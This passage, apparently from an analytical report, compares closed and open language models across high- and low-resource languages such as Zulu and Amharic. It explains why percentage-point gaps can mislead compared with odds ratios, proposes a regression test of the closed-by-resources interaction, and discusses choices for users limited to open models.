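Training data is a more plausible explanation for a difference that large. OpenAI may have trained on more Zulu than Alibaba did, but neither company publishes the figures that would settle the question, and open weights don't reveal them. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on models for Portuguese, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, which others can reproduce, and notes that the latter remain rare, especially for low-resource languages. If more Zulu text explains the gap, an open model trained on the same text should do about as well.

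Post-training could matter for the same reason. Monjur and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B extra training on 450 of their website tasks, rewarding each action that had the same effect as the one in a reference solution. Both models improved by around 5 points, with larger gains in the other four languages than in English. The test used new tasks on the same six websites, so the gains may not carry over to other sites. Still, the result shows that a little training can narrow a language gap without changing a model's size or whether it is open.

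### Points, odds and the ends of the scale

A gap in percentage points can grow even if the closed model's advantage stays the same. Scores cannot rise above 100%, so two good models must be close together on an easy test. Suppose that a closed model's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are four times the open model's in every language:

| Open model (%) | Closed model (%) | Gap (points) |
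|---|---|---|
| 95 | 98.7 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 94.1 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 30.8 | 20.8 |

The gap between the closed and open models' scores grows eightfold as the open model's score falls from 95% to 50%, even though the closed model's underlying advantage stays the same. The gap then shrinks as the open model's score gets near the bottom of the scale.

The *DeepSEA* result looks like a case of this. In English, Gemini's odds were 99.2 / 0.8 = 124 and Gemma's were 96.0 / 4.0 = 24, a ratio of 5.2. In the low-resource tier, Gemini's odds were 26.8 and Gemma's were 5.1, a ratio of 5.3. The gap in percentage points quadrupled, but the ratio of the odds barely changed. The English ratio is imprecise because Gemini got only two of the 250 English problems wrong, and one more mistake would have reduced the ratio to 3.4.

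A closed model's lead can grow in percentage points while shrinking in odds. On the website tasks, GPT-6 Luna's lead over Gemma3-27B grew from 30.7 points in English to 34.7 in Amharic, but the ratio of their odds fell from 4.5 to 4.3. The medical results are more robust, because the odds ratios also rose. The closed models' average odds were 1.5 times those of Qwen3-32B in English and 8 times in Zulu. For Gemma3-27B, the ratio rose only from 2.8 to 3.5, much less than the gap in points suggests.

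*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, and its current version includes models from 2026. Scores near the maximum or near chance limit how far closed models can lead open ones on this test. On questions translated from English, the best open model tested, Gemma 4 31B, scored 91.0% in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones, so a closed model could lead it by at most 9 points in the high tier and 25 in the low tier. In Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria, no model scored above 33%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so an open model that guessed would trail the best closed one by at most 8 points.

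The researchers chose not to compare open models directly with closed systems, which they plot only as a reference line. But they report that closed systems also score lower in low-resource languages.

Scores near chance can hide differences in other ways. Chen and Jumelet tested how well Gemma 3 models judge grammar, both by asking the models a question and by comparing the probabilities the models give to two sentences. The models were less accurate when they had to answer a question. For the smallest model, the difference was 22.8 points in the highest resource tier and 3.5 in the lowest, where it was small only because the model was already close to guessing.

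The same thing happened with weak open models in MM-JudgeBench. InternVL-3.5-1B scored 54.3% in both English and Kazakh, while GPT-5 scored slightly lower in Kazakh than in English, so GPT-5's lead was slightly smaller in Kazakh.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) measured the share of requests that a model could handle at a confidence threshold of 0.9. The share for English was 11 percentage points higher than for the median language with GPT-6 Luna, and 16, 25 and 11 points higher with three open models. By this measure, the third open model appears as even across languages as GPT-6 Luna, but it handled no requests in 12 languages.

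Users care about the gap in percentage points, because it measures how many more questions per hundred one model gets right. Comparing odds is a better way to tell whether a model's relative advantage changes between languages. A study that reports a growing gap should give both measures, and should exclude or separately analyze any languages in which the models are close to guessing.

### A test of the interaction

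The claim is about an interaction between whether a model is closed and how many resources a language has. Separate averages for closed and open models do not test this. A regression can, if it predicts whether each model answers each question correctly in each language:

log-odds = model + language + question + β × closed × resources

Here "closed" is 1 for a closed model and 0 for an open one, and "resources" is the logarithm of the amount of text in the language. The first three terms account for models that are better in every language, languages that are harder for every model, and questions that are harder in every language. If β is negative, closed models lead by more in languages with less text. If β is zero, they may still lead, but by the same odds ratio in every language.

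The regression also needs interactions between resources and each measurable rival explanation, such as model size, release date and reasoning budget. Otherwise β will include their effects. Researchers should measure resources by amount of text rather than by tier where possible.

The margin of error must reflect the number of languages rather than the number of answers, as Davey and colleagues note about their own regression. Here it must also reflect the number of models, because each model is either closed or open for all of its answers. The regression should therefore allow the effect of resources to vary by model and the closed-open difference to vary by language.

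Comparing how much each model lost gives a rough check without the full regression. In *HealMed*, the five closed models had the five smallest losses among 14 models. If openness made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. For the eight models on the website tasks, chance would favour the closed models at least as strongly as observed about one time in five.

The medical figure overstates the evidence because two of the closed models come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and models from the same company share methods and data. The check also does not remove the effects of model size or age. It supports the narrower conclusion that the leading closed models in that study lost less performance in Swahili and Zulu than the open models did.

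The cleanest comparison would pair closed and open models of known and similar size, age and reasoning budget, and test them in several languages at each resource level. Companies that make both kinds, such as Google and OpenAI, could do this, but outsiders can't because they don't know the closed models' sizes or training data.

### People who can use only open models

The size of the gap matters more than its cause to someone choosing a model today. A clinic limited to open models would have a reasonably good option in English, where Qwen3-32B scored within about 7 points of the best closed model on the medical tests. In Zulu, the best of the three open models in the table scored 49.8%, compared with 80.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Neither Zulu score would justify using a model without a doctor's supervision, and the open model, which was wrong about half the time, would be of little use even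 with supervision.

The best open model in English may be a poor choice in another language. Qwen3-32B beat Gemma-3-27B by 11 points in English but trailed it by 19 in Zulu. Testing a few open models in the language itself is much safer than relying on its resource tier.

Limited hardware makes the problem worse. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that Marathi needs a model about three times as large for equivalent results. Kimi K2, the open model that came within 6 points of the best closed model in Ghanaian languages, has about a trillion parameters and needs far more expensive hardware than a 27-billion-parameter model. Closed models can also be expensive to use in these languages, because high token premiums raise the price of processing the same text.

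Open models have a practical advantage because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train them further. Monjur and colleagues gained about 5 points this way, which is useful but small compared with the gap that remains. In Amharic, Gemma3-12B completed 29.3% of the website tasks before the extra training, while GPT-5.6 Luna completed 68.7%.
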